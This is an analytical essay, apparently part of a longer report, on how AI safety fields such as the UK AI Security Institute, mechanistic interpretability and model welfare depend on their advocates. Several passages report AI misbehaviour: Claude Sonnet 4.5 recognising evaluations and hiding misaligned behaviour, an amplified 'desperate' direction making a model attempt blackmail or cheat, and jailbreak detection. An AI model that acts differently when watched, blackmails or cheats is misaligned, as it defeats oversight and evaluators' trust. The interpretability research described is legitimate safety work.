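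The summit also led to a little progress. At a follow-up meeting that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, including thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further protection. The promises were voluntary, but the companies had adopted them as rules, so the summit produced more than attention.

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election to the Labour Party. Voters had hardly been thinking about AI, so his departure was not a sign that AI safety was losing support. His departure resembles the sudden deaths of scientists in this respect, and it is a better test of an advocate's importance than the resignations at OpenAI. But it is only one case, and Sunak had already created a permanent institution before he left.

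#### Money and staff

The institute grew. The government said in May 2024 that the institute had over 30 technical staff. By 2025 its recruitment material described more than 100, with a budget of about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article does not give the spending period, so it is unclear how much the annual budget will rise.

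The extra money came more than two years after Sunak left office, and he deserves little direct credit for it. The government announced it after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing, and in the same week that a serious flaw in the programming language PHP forced governments and companies to shut down websites. But the government could give the money to an institute that already had staff and experience. If the institute hadn't existed, ministers might have spent the autumn deciding whether to create it.

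Some of the Sunak government's appointees also stayed. Hogarth was still chair in February 2025. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, later became a director of the institute. In November 2026 he and his fellow director wrote to another prime minister about AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

#### The new name

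The clearest change was to the institute's mandate. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also gain a criminal misuse team and work with the defence ministry's scientists.

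Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. Critics were less sure. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that safety is the broader term and can include misinformation and effects on society. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, saw a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, which it considers risky in themselves.

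The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. Ten days after the announcement, he told the House of Commons that risks could come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute then ran the Alignment Project, which had £30 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, even though persuasion is closer to an effect on society than to a cyberattack. It also found that freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading commercial ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

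These results show what AI systems can do, but the institute has no power to stop a company releasing a model. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

#### Did losing Sunak matter?

Sunak might well have accepted a similar change of name if he had won the election. The American institute, which had never depended on him, also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. France had agreed to host the next international meeting while he was still in office, and it called the February 2025 event the AI Action Summit. The same change of emphasis occurred in three countries, so a shift in international politics explains it better than one prime minister's departure.

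Britain may still have lost influence that budgets and staff numbers don't measure. A prime minister who cares about a subject can raise it with other heads of government and overrule a reluctant department. A technology secretary has less power to do either. It is hard to know how much Sunak would have used that power in a second term, or whether he would have turned the companies' voluntary promises into law.

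The institute and the Superalignment team both began in 2023 with a powerful supporter and a large public promise, but only the institute survived. Parliament funded the institute through a government department, and ministers of both parties could take credit for its work. The Superalignment team had to ask for computing power every quarter from executives who also needed it for products. This comparison suggests that a regular budget protects a project better than a prominent leader does. But governments also face less pressure than companies to release new products, which may explain part of the difference.

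The institute has since lost more people who worked directly on alignment. In June 2026 its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and several members of its alignment team helped to found Resolution, which also took in the agent foundations researchers. They left while the institute's funding was secure, so a lack of money is an unlikely explanation. Their move may have helped alignment work overall, because Resolution's grant pays for computing power as well as salaries. But if the institute does not replace them, its total budget and staff could keep growing while its attention to alignment falls.

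## Case histories of advocates who built a research area

OpenAI's Superalignment team and MIRI's Agent Foundations team each depended on one employer, and each lost its place there when the leaders stopped supporting it. A research area is more likely to survive such a loss if its advocates have already persuaded other organisations to work on it. Mechanistic interpretability, whose best-known advocates are Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, has this wider support, but model welfare probably does not yet. The best-known advocate of model welfare inside an AI company is Kyle Fish, whom Anthropic hired in 2024.

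### Chris Olah and the first circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps by which a trained network computes its answers, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program. The encyclopedia article *Mechanistic interpretability* credits Olah with coining the name and leading the early work. Computer scientists had already spent years on the wider effort to explain trained models, under names such as "explainable AI". In 2018, Olah and his colleagues at the research group Google Brain combined several existing techniques to explore what the neurons in an image recognition network responded to.

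Olah then led the Clarity team at OpenAI, which published the first of a series of articles on "circuits" in March 2020. The team proposed studying a network closely, part by part, as a biologist studies cells. A "feature" is something the network has learned to detect, such as a wheel or a car window. A "circuit" is a set of connected features that compute something together, such as wheel and window detectors that feed into a car detector. The team also suggested that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If so, researchers can study whichever network they have and expect their findings to help people studying others.

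This vocabulary divided an enormous problem into small ones. A researcher could spend three months on one circuit in a small model, and others would recognise the result as a contribution.

Olah also gave the new field somewhere to publish. The first articles appeared between March 2020 and April 2021 in *Distill*, an online journal he had helped found. After he co-founded Anthropic, his team started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that has published the team's papers since December 2021, along with exercises, informal videos and descriptions of its software. Other people spread his ideas too. While he was still at OpenAI, a fellow researcher wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* to help readers think about a question as Olah would.

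Olah continued the research at three employers, so its survival in those years is weak evidence of what would have happened without him. The work of people who took it elsewhere is better evidence.

### Nanda's tools, problems and students

Nanda worked on Olah's team at Anthropic after graduating from Cambridge and doing several internships. By the time the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him, he had left, was producing materials to help build the field, and was about to join Google DeepMind. He had written TransformerLens, a free software library for reading and altering a language model's internal activity, and a list of 200 open problems sorted by difficulty, so newcomers no longer had to write their own software or find their own research question. Other people have since taken over maintaining the library.

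Nanda came to lead DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He also trained about 50 researchers through the MATS programme, according to his mentor profile there, *Neel Nanda*. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, describes the field as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If the field has 300 researchers, Nanda's alumni could make up at most a sixth of it, and if it has 900, about an eighteenth. His own effect is probably smaller than either figure, because some alumni will have moved to other work, and MATS selects able people who are already interested, many of whom would have found another supervisor.

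By January 2025 the field had a collective agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out what researchers still needed to solve. A similar list about two years earlier had been one person's project, but this paper had authors from at least 15 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and small non-profits such as Apollo Research. The authors included Nanda but not Olah.

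The 15 organisations have separate budgets, so no single employer could end the work. They are less independent intellectually, because many of their researchers learned the subject from the same few people and used the same methods, one of which had come to dominate.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches a concept people can recognise. Olah's team at Anthropic made the technique popular in 2023. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the researcher who writes as agarriga places the peak of the enthusiasm in 2024. Nanda's team spent most of that year on the technique.

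In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of Nanda's team reported a test of whether the dictionaries were useful. They wanted to detect users asking a model for help with something harmful, including those who disguised the request with a "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's refusals. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. The simplest detector, a linear probe, learns from labelled examples which direction in the model's internal activity goes with harmful requests. The alternative used only dictionary entries. The researchers expected it to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less easily misled by accidental patterns in the training examples.

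| Detector | On familiar kinds of request | On new jailbreaks and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One dictionary entry | Failed to fit even the training examples | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 dictionary entries | Good | Distinctly worse than the probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It said this experiment alone would not have been enough for that decision, and cited other groups' negative results on related tasks. It still expected the technique to help in some situations, and had used the dictionaries to find flaws in its training data.

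Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that handle new cases better, so the failure could be due to a wrong assumption about detectors, not a fault in the dictionaries. He also thought that when a simple method beats an elaborate one, researchers should sometimes lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failures and the difficulty of finding good uses for the technique. Marks agreed that many of these reasons were sound. He had never expected complete dictionaries, but granted that people who had expected them had more reason to change their minds.

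The next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for more work on interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that nobody can stop AI progress, but people can influence the order in which things are built. He wanted reliable ways to look inside models before the most powerful ones arrived, set Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027, and urged other companies to invest more. He could also put Anthropic's staff and computing power behind the argument, which few researchers could do. It is unknown whether rival companies hired anyone because of the essay.

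In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) contrasted Amodei's optimism with DeepMind's decision to lower the priority of mechanistic interpretability. But Nanda's team at DeepMind had only lowered the priority of basic research on one of its techniques, and planned to continue with others. Readers who relied on this account would have thought the team had given up on far more than it had.

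### The pragmatic programme

The team made a larger change in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had stopped trying to explain almost completely how networks work, and called on other researchers to take a similar approach. It asked them to choose a "North Star", a goal that would be a useful step towards making advanced AI go well, and then a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It advised them to try the simplest method first, and usually to move on if two weeks of open-ended exploration produced nothing that a task could confirm.

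Its main example came from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team there compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one saying that it was in a test and one saying that it was talking to a real user. The difference in activity gave a direction that roughly represented "this is a test". When the researchers subtracted that direction while the model was working, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

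This is progress in the strict sense, since a company needed to check a model and its interpretability researchers repaired a test that had stopped working. DeepMind's team noted that the subtraction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, though it doubted this. Sparse autoencoders had not done better than the simple subtraction. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concluded that trying to understand models almost completely had been useless for this problem. That may be too harsh, because the people who solved it had learned to work with a model's internal activity on projects with that ambition.

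Some researchers objected that the new approach would discourage important discoveries. One commenter on DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The same week, an OpenAI researcher published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing mainly that future systems will differ from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning. Researchers had also made progress. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour of a language model had taken more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's newer method could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it did this in small models that the researchers had trained specially to be easy to understand, and it remains uncertain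 whether the method can explain existing models.

### Evidence or reputation

It is hard to tell whether Nanda or the evidence persuaded the researchers who changed direction, since others had reached similar conclusions before him. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 discussion, had already called for research that either proved useful on some task or came with a clear argument that it eventually would. At the end of 2024, *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* explained one researcher's decision to leave mechanistic work when public enthusiasm for it was at its height.

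Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders' apparent successes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they had wanted the technique to succeed, but promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a good alternative. Smith and colleagues cited this work as parallel evidence. It was a separate experiment, but the judgement was not entirely independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan were among its five authors.

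Researchers mostly cite evidence as the reason for later technical work. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, say they tested the technique because negative results were accumulating. On artificial data whose correct features were known, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. That result would count against the technique regardless of Nanda's prominence. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reader's review of the pragmatic programme, likewise cites the Sonnet 4.5 result to support the programme.

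Nanda's reputation had a clearer effect on what people discussed. Within days of his post, David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, was asked for his opinion of it at a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Bau answered with the history of Venetian glassmaking and published his answer as an essay, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). *The Field at a Glance*, a newcomer's notes on the subject, repeats the terms "North Star" and "proxy task". In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the critic Yogesh reports meeting the pragmatic view more often lately and introduces it with Nanda's announcement. An unknown researcher with the same experiments would probably not have set the topic for a conference workshop.

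Reputation may also have helped create the enthusiasm that Nanda later criticised. One long-standing sceptic blamed the field's "genius worship culture", particularly its admiration for Olah, for keeping the approach dominant for years. The sceptic noted with surprise that many readers disagreed. The early results were striking enough to attract people on their own, and agarriga still considers the technique the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a model uses, though it didn't help in agarriga's own research. But if dozens of researchers chose it mainly because Olah's team had, his prominence increased attention to interpretability while slowing progress on it.

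This account rests on a small number of documents, and people rarely write that they changed their research because someone famous did. The number of interpretability papers more than doubled in 2025, so there was no general retreat from the subject, but that total doesn't show how many of the papers' authors stopped using sparse autoencoders. Even DeepMind did not drop them completely. Three weeks after the December announcement, it released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use.

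### Interpretability in 2026

Researchers pursued both approaches in 2026. Supporters of the ambitious approach held a workshop on what they could learn from statistical physics. Anthropic's interpretability team identified 171 "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to states such as desperation and affect its behavior. According to the newsletter *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to attempt blackmail or cheat on its tasks. The research gives auditors something to look for, though it doesn't show that the model feels desperate.

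Start-ups had also entered the field. One of them, Goodfire, wanted to use interpretability while a model is still in training. Its *Intentional Design* describes predicting what a model will learn from each piece of data and then changing what it learns if necessary. A company with such a plan needs customers or investors more than it needs Olah's approval, and it could abandon safety work that doesn't sell.

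Nanda now expects less from the field than he once did. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He became pessimistic about the ambitious approach in mid-2024, according to his MATS profile. That was before the main negative results appeared, so his doubts may have determined which experiments his team ran.

### Kyle Fish and model welfare

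Fish joined Anthropic's alignment science team in mid-September 2024 to study whether AI systems could have welfare and what companies should do about it. Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* called him the company's first full-time employee on the subject, and 80,000 Hours later described him as the first at any major AI company. According to MATS's *Kyle Fish*, he had previously co-founded three organisations, including Eleos AI Research, a non-profit devoted to AI welfare.

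That autumn he co-wrote "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" with philosophers including David Chalmers and Jeff Sebo. The paper argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, or will have interests of their own, in the near future, though it does not claim that current systems are conscious. Given that possibility, it recommends that companies acknowledge the question, start assessing their models and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate moral concern.

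Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. *Anthropic's model welfare announcement*, by another founder of Eleos, called it the most significant step so far by a leading laboratory. Anthropic had cited the report and Chalmers's reputation in support of its announcement. The report was not entirely outside advice, since Fish had helped to write its case for companies to act and Anthropic then acted on it through him. But Chalmers had also put his name to the argument, which gave it a standing that Fish could not have given it.

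#### What the assessments measure

Anthropic then began to include welfare assessments in its system cards, which describe how it tested a new model. For Claude Opus 4, researchers offered the model tasks to see which it would choose or avoid, and let two copies talk to each other with little instruction. *Anthropic's Model Welfare Program*, a set of study notes, reports that the model strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks and showed patterns of apparent distress. Pairs of copies also repeatedly drifted into exchanges on spiritual themes, which Fish called a "spiritual bliss attractor". Anthropic later allowed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to end conversations in extreme cases, such as persistent requests for sexual material involving children.

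Eleos has also interviewed Claude for Anthropic about its preferences and well-being. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* compares this to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. The comparison is partly fair, because Anthropic trains Claude on how to talk about itself. Robert Long, who directs Eleos, agrees that people should not take the answers at face value. He thinks asking is still worthwhile because models' reports may become more meaningful as the models improve, and because it sets a precedent in case a later model is conscious.

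Letting Claude end conversations counts as progress on policy because a company adopted it as a rule. It is unclear whether the rule has made anything better off, since nobody knows whether Claude has any welfare to protect. Some critics conclude that welfare assessments are pointless while so little is known about consciousness. Fish answers, in Rodriguez's summary of their interview, that the work has to start now because there is so much to learn about doing the assessments well.

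#### Suleyman's objections

The most prominent opponent is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In August 2025 he published an essay on "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that appear to have feelings whether or not they do. In a version the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) ran that September, he called extending moral consideration to AI "both premature and dangerous". He expects some people to come to believe that AI systems suffer and to campaign for AI rights, which would divide societies already arguing about identity. Jackson (2025) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is 'Dangerous'* that he also fears the idea will feed users' delusions and deepen their dependence on chatbots. Suleyman's alternative, which Willison quotes, is to build systems that never claim to have feelings or to want to live autonomously.

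Part of this objection doesn't depend on whether AI can be conscious. A chatbot that persuades lonely people it suffers may harm them even if it feels nothing. But a company that trained its models never to mention feelings would not settle whether they have interests, and would lose one possible source of evidence. Larissa Schiavo of Eleos replied that companies can work on welfare and safety at the same time (AiNews' *Industry Reacts to Microsoft's Warning on 'Seemingly Conscious AI'*). Fish also denies that the two are fundamentally in tension.

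Suleyman later co-wrote a paper on the same risk, which did not claim to have evidence either way about whether AI systems could be conscious. *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"* criticises the paper's authors for saying that they all worked for Microsoft without calling this a conflict of interest, even though laws protecting AI systems could cost developers a great deal. Anthropic has interests too, since a reputation for taking its models' welfare seriously may help it to recruit, and talk of possible consciousness makes a product sound impressive.

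His opposition probably gave model welfare more publicity than a technical appendix to a system card could have. Newspapers and technology sites that had little reason to write about Fish covered a dispute involving a Microsoft executive.

#### Who works on it

There seems to be no published count of people working on model welfare. The visible participants are Anthropic, Eleos and university philosophers such as Chalmers and Sebo. The subject hardly appears at the main machine learning conferences, although philosophers usually publish elsewhere.

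No other large laboratory has visibly started a comparable programme. The Key Executives, a business site, lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies investing in research on AI consciousness, but names no team or amount. The 2026 newsletter that described the emotion vectors still placed Anthropic ahead of the other laboratories on welfare. A few researchers elsewhere may be working on the question without publishing assessments.

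### What would survive a departure

The two areas differ most in how many employers pay for the work, and the differences in tools and training partly follow from that.

| | Mechanistic interpretability | Model welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | At least 15 organisations represented on one 2025 paper | Anthropic, Eleos and some university philosophers |
| Shared tools | Free software and collections of trained autoencoders | Interviews and preference tests, mainly on Anthropic's models |
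| Training routes | About 50 MATS alumni of Nanda alone, plus university groups | Fish mentors at MATS, but his profile there lists safety topics and not welfare |
| Money | Company and university salaries, $50 million raised by Goodfire, few dedicated grants | Anthropic's staff and Eleos; no published total |

If Olah left Anthropic, mechanistic interpretability would almost certainly continue elsewhere. The main loss would be at Anthropic, whose researchers can study the inside of its largest models while outsiders cannot. The company would decide whether its interpretability team kept its staff and computing power, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit gives it a practical reason to keep them. That reason would matter more without Olah there to argue for long-term research.

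Nanda's change of mind is the closest thing to a test of whether a research area depends on its advocate. By the end of 2025 he had publicly stopped supporting the attempt to reach a near-complete understanding of neural networks, but people at OpenAI and elsewhere continued it. When Yudkowsky and Soares lost confidence in agent foundations, the researchers lost their salaries because MIRI employed them all. Nanda could redirect only one of several teams. Some students may still have avoided the ambitious approach because of him, but no record would show this.

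Model welfare research seems to depend more on Anthropic than on Fish. He has already left Eleos, one of the organisations he helped to start. It continued under Long and later interviewed Claude using access that Anthropic provided, so at least some of the work can go on without him. If Fish resigned from Anthropic, the company could appoint someone else and keep testing each new model. But Eleos would lose its access if Anthropic lost interest, and the field would lose its only known programme at a large developer, even if Fish wanted to continue. The philosophical arguments would remain in either case, since they need no access to a company's models.

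### Whether better models would have been enough

Improvements in AI may explain much of the growth of both subjects. DeepMind's team gives this as a main reason for changing direction. Researchers had worried for years that a model might behave differently when it recognised a test, but saw hardly any sign of it before 2025. Once models schemed or cheated, interpretability researchers had much more to explain. The paper counts also fit this explanation, since the number of interpretability papers grew fastest in 2025.

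Olah's team published its first circuits articles in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and studied networks that classified images. Better language models therefore cannot explain how mechanistic interpretability began. Without Olah, researchers would probably still have wanted to look inside language models once companies depended on them, but they might have started later and without a shared vocabulary, free software or trained researchers to draw on. Nanda supplied much of the software and training, so part of Olah's contribution would have depended on someone like Nanda coming along.

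Model welfare became a more natural question once chatbots could talk fluently about their feelings, and both Suleyman's warning and Fish's research start from that fact. Sebo doubts that current systems are conscious but expects the idea to become more plausible as they improve. OpenAI and Google had models about as capable as Anthropic's, but only Anthropic is known to have created a welfare programme, so something about the company besides its models' capabilities must have mattered. That could have been Fish, but Anthropic had decided to employ somebody on the subject before he could influence it as an employee, and it might have found another candidate.

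## Interviews and ethnography on deference within the field

Interviewers can ask researchers whether they chose a problem because they trusted somebody well known, which publication records rarely show. The answers need careful interpretation, because most people would rather say they chose their work on its merits, and some don't notice whom they are following. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, thought that many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring".

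To defer is to accept a judgement because of who made it, without checking the reasons. A student who takes up interpretability because Chris Olah thinks it important is deferring. A second student might privately disagree with Olah but choose interpretability for the jobs, and a third might read the same experiments as Olah and reach the same view independently. All three end up writing the same kind of paper, so their papers don't show which of them deferred.

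### From a web forum to a career

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the field develops and sustains itself. They examined web forums, career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

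Ahmed and colleagues begin with an invented student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, decides on a career in AI risk and takes a job building language models. They say this approximates a real path. If so, a famous writer can influence a newcomer's choice of problem long before the two meet. The book may determine which dangers the student takes seriously, and a careers adviser may then suggest organisations that work on those dangers.

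Anyone can inspect the forums, papers and prizes. One prize came from the Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, the fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities for three propositions, such as whether developers would build artificial general intelligence by 2043. The fund invited people to disagree with its estimates, but the prize also gave them a reason to work on the questions it had chosen.

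Whether such practices keep one community's beliefs from changing is a matter of interpretation. Every research field has places where newcomers learn what counts as good work. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety researchers follow their leaders more than other researchers do.

The paper's critics have said little about this. When somebody shared it on a forum that many AI safety researchers read, one commenter criticized the writing, saying the introduction was hard to read and never stated the main finding. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* relies on the paper's account of a culture and describes that culture as driving much of today's research. A better objection is that people who share these forums disagree about basic questions in interviews and surveys.

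A talk notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, mentions a second project by Ahmed and colleagues, on the working practices of alignment researchers. That project could tell us more about deference, because someone watching a team choose its next experiment can see whose opinion decides the choice.

### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

*The Seeker's Game* describes everyday behaviour in Berkeley, where many AI safety researchers live. Its author visited in February 2023, formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked casually with about 30, most of them involved in alignment. The author then turned the experiences of about ten people into short stories under invented names and asked those people to correct the drafts.

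"Hamlet", a young researcher, avoids asking questions that might make him look stupid, because he came to Berkeley to find mentors and collaborators. A chance meeting gets "Valentine" into an office party, where he talks to well-known researchers whose ideas may help his work. "Seyton" doesn't criticise other people's research, because he expects long, tedious arguments and reviewers often can't stay anonymous.

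If newcomers hide their confusion and experienced colleagues hold back their criticism, a prominent researcher's weak idea will look better supported than it is, even if none of them believes it. Newcomers may then take the silence for agreement.

Months after the interviews, the author asked each interviewee whether they still endorsed their story. For 9 of the 23 stories, including five of the six about self-censorship at work, they had weakened or withdrawn their endorsement. The interviewees may have exaggerated at first, or they may have since become established enough to speak freely. The author chose some stories because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such pressures exist but not how common they are.

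### What 17 experts thought had gone wrong

McLean interviewed experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Many held what he calls traditional views, but he found more opposition to those views than he had expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, while two rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, and four expected something quite different. McLean counted only people who gave a clear view, so the others did not necessarily disagree with either side.

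McLean probably increased the disagreement by choosing people partly for their diversity of opinion and asking them to answer from their own understanding without deferring to others. The interviews are therefore good evidence that experts can disagree when asked to think for themselves, but not of how often they do so at work.

When asked about the field's mistakes, four people said that too few of its members thought independently and that some were too willing to adopt the opinions of a few people, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worried about "hero worship". Jamie Bernardi thought the problem was more serious now that the field had a major voice in policy, because governments could end up relying on the judgement of very few people.

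Eight interviewees called the field too insular. Some thought it had dismissed AI ethics or neglected the social sciences, and others complained that it published too little in academic journals or used off-putting jargon. Nine thought it relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. This is the most specific criticism of named advocates, but nobody from MIRI was available to respond to it.

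Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended MIRI's research. He said that when MIRI did much of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. Researchers who moved from theory to experiments in those years could have been responding to the same new models rather than to one another.

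Daniel Filan gave another example of opinion following events. He recalled that, not long before, many people had expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Expectations changed when language models became the exciting breakthrough. Shared excitement about a breakthrough can lead many people to the same mistake without any leader misleading them.

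### A disputed poll of the field's leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed attendees. They published the answers of the 59 who gave permission. Of these, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, such as by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents wanted slightly fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, which had been the field's central worry for two decades.

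A commenter objected to how the organisers had produced this agreement. According to the commenter, the organisers invited people partly because they already held similar views, then gave them a reading list with memos by high-status people who wanted more work on human takeover. They then polled the attendees and presented the result as what leaders and key thinkers believed, the commenter wrote. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

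One of the organisers replied that it was fair to select people concerned about existential risk for an event on that topic. The organiser accepted that the agenda and some popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some people had read them before answering. But the organisers chose which memos to highlight only at the beginning, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI, which include human takeover, did very well, while some of the organisers' own choices got fewer votes. The organiser also thought many people had answered before reading the memos, but did not have the full data.

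The votes show that attendees did not simply follow the organisers, though some may have voted for a memo because they admired its writer. Still, the memos would have needed a large effect to create the majority, since at least 14 of the 43 would have had to ask for more resources only because of what they had read. If the organisers kept records of when people opened the memos and submitted the survey, they could compare the answers of people who had already read the memos with those of people who had not.

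That comparison would not address the choice of guests. Another commenter named five groups with distinct views, including those around MIRI, Anthropic and the campaign to pause AI, and suggested asking whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics from each. An attendee thought about half of the groups were decently represented. Such divisions are hard to reconcile with the idea of one coherent community, although the groups could still share forums and funders.

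A poll also counts a leader's opinion more than once if other people have adopted it. If 20 attendees took their view from a leader's memo and the leader also voted, the poll would record 21 votes based on one person's reasoning.

### When it makes sense to follow a leader

Newcomers can't check every argument before they start work, so they have to trust somebody. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Only 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and most were unfamiliar with scalable oversight. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample knew less than the others about some technical parts of machine learning. Each group would have to rely on the other for some things.

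A simple calculation shows when following a leader helps. Suppose a group has to decide whether a method is worth pursuing, and each member, judging alone, would be right 70% of the time. The table gives the chance that the group decides correctly.

| How the group decides | 5 researchers | 25 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges alone and the majority wins | 84% | 98% |
| Everyone copies one ordinary member | 70% | 70% |
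| Everyone copies a leader who is right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |

A group of five researchers does better by following the good leader than by voting, while a group of 25 does better by voting. Deference may therefore have made more sense when the field had only a handful of people. But the advantage of voting depends on the 25 making independent mistakes. If they all learned the subject from the same essays, they will tend to be wrong about the same things, and adding people will help much less.

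A larger number of organisations could make researchers' judgements more independent. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 24 organisations founded in 2024, the most in any year, although its compiler searched recent years more thoroughly. As with the interpretability groups, separate organisations may still share mentors and funders.

Following a leader can also leave good approaches without researchers, even if the leader is right about which is best. Suppose that one approach has a 60% chance of working, another has an independent 40% chance, and 50 researchers are enough to test either. If 100 researchers all choose the first, they have a 60% chance of success. If they divide equally, they have a 76% chance that at least one approach works. But if each approach needed all 100 researchers, dividing would guarantee failure, and a leader who got everyone to work on the same approach would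 help.

*Expert Survey* (2025) warns that newcomers and funders may follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out less publicised but more useful work. It gives this as a reason for conducting a survey, not as a finding. The warning is plausible for interpretability, which was also the most popular research direction among McLean's experts, with six in favour and two against. But a topic may be popular because it is promising, and nobody knows how useful the neglected work would have been.

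### Mentors and the choice of topic

Most newcomers learn about prominent researchers' views through a supervisor or a training programme. Frickel and Gross thought recruiting sites of this kind were important to a movement's success. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, and the programme's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A small group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of this training. One of them, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

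With so many applicants, mentors can choose people who already agree with them. Suppose a mentor has five places and 100 applicants, ten of whom already want to work on the mentor's problem. If the mentor picks five of those ten, all five will probably go on to work on it, but the mentor will have changed nobody's topic. If the mentor picks five of the other 90 and they stay with the problem, the mentor may have redirected all five. A count of the mentor's alumni, like the one for Nanda, would be the same in both cases. A programme could distinguish selection from influence by asking applicants for their preferred problem in advance, then tracking those it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected.

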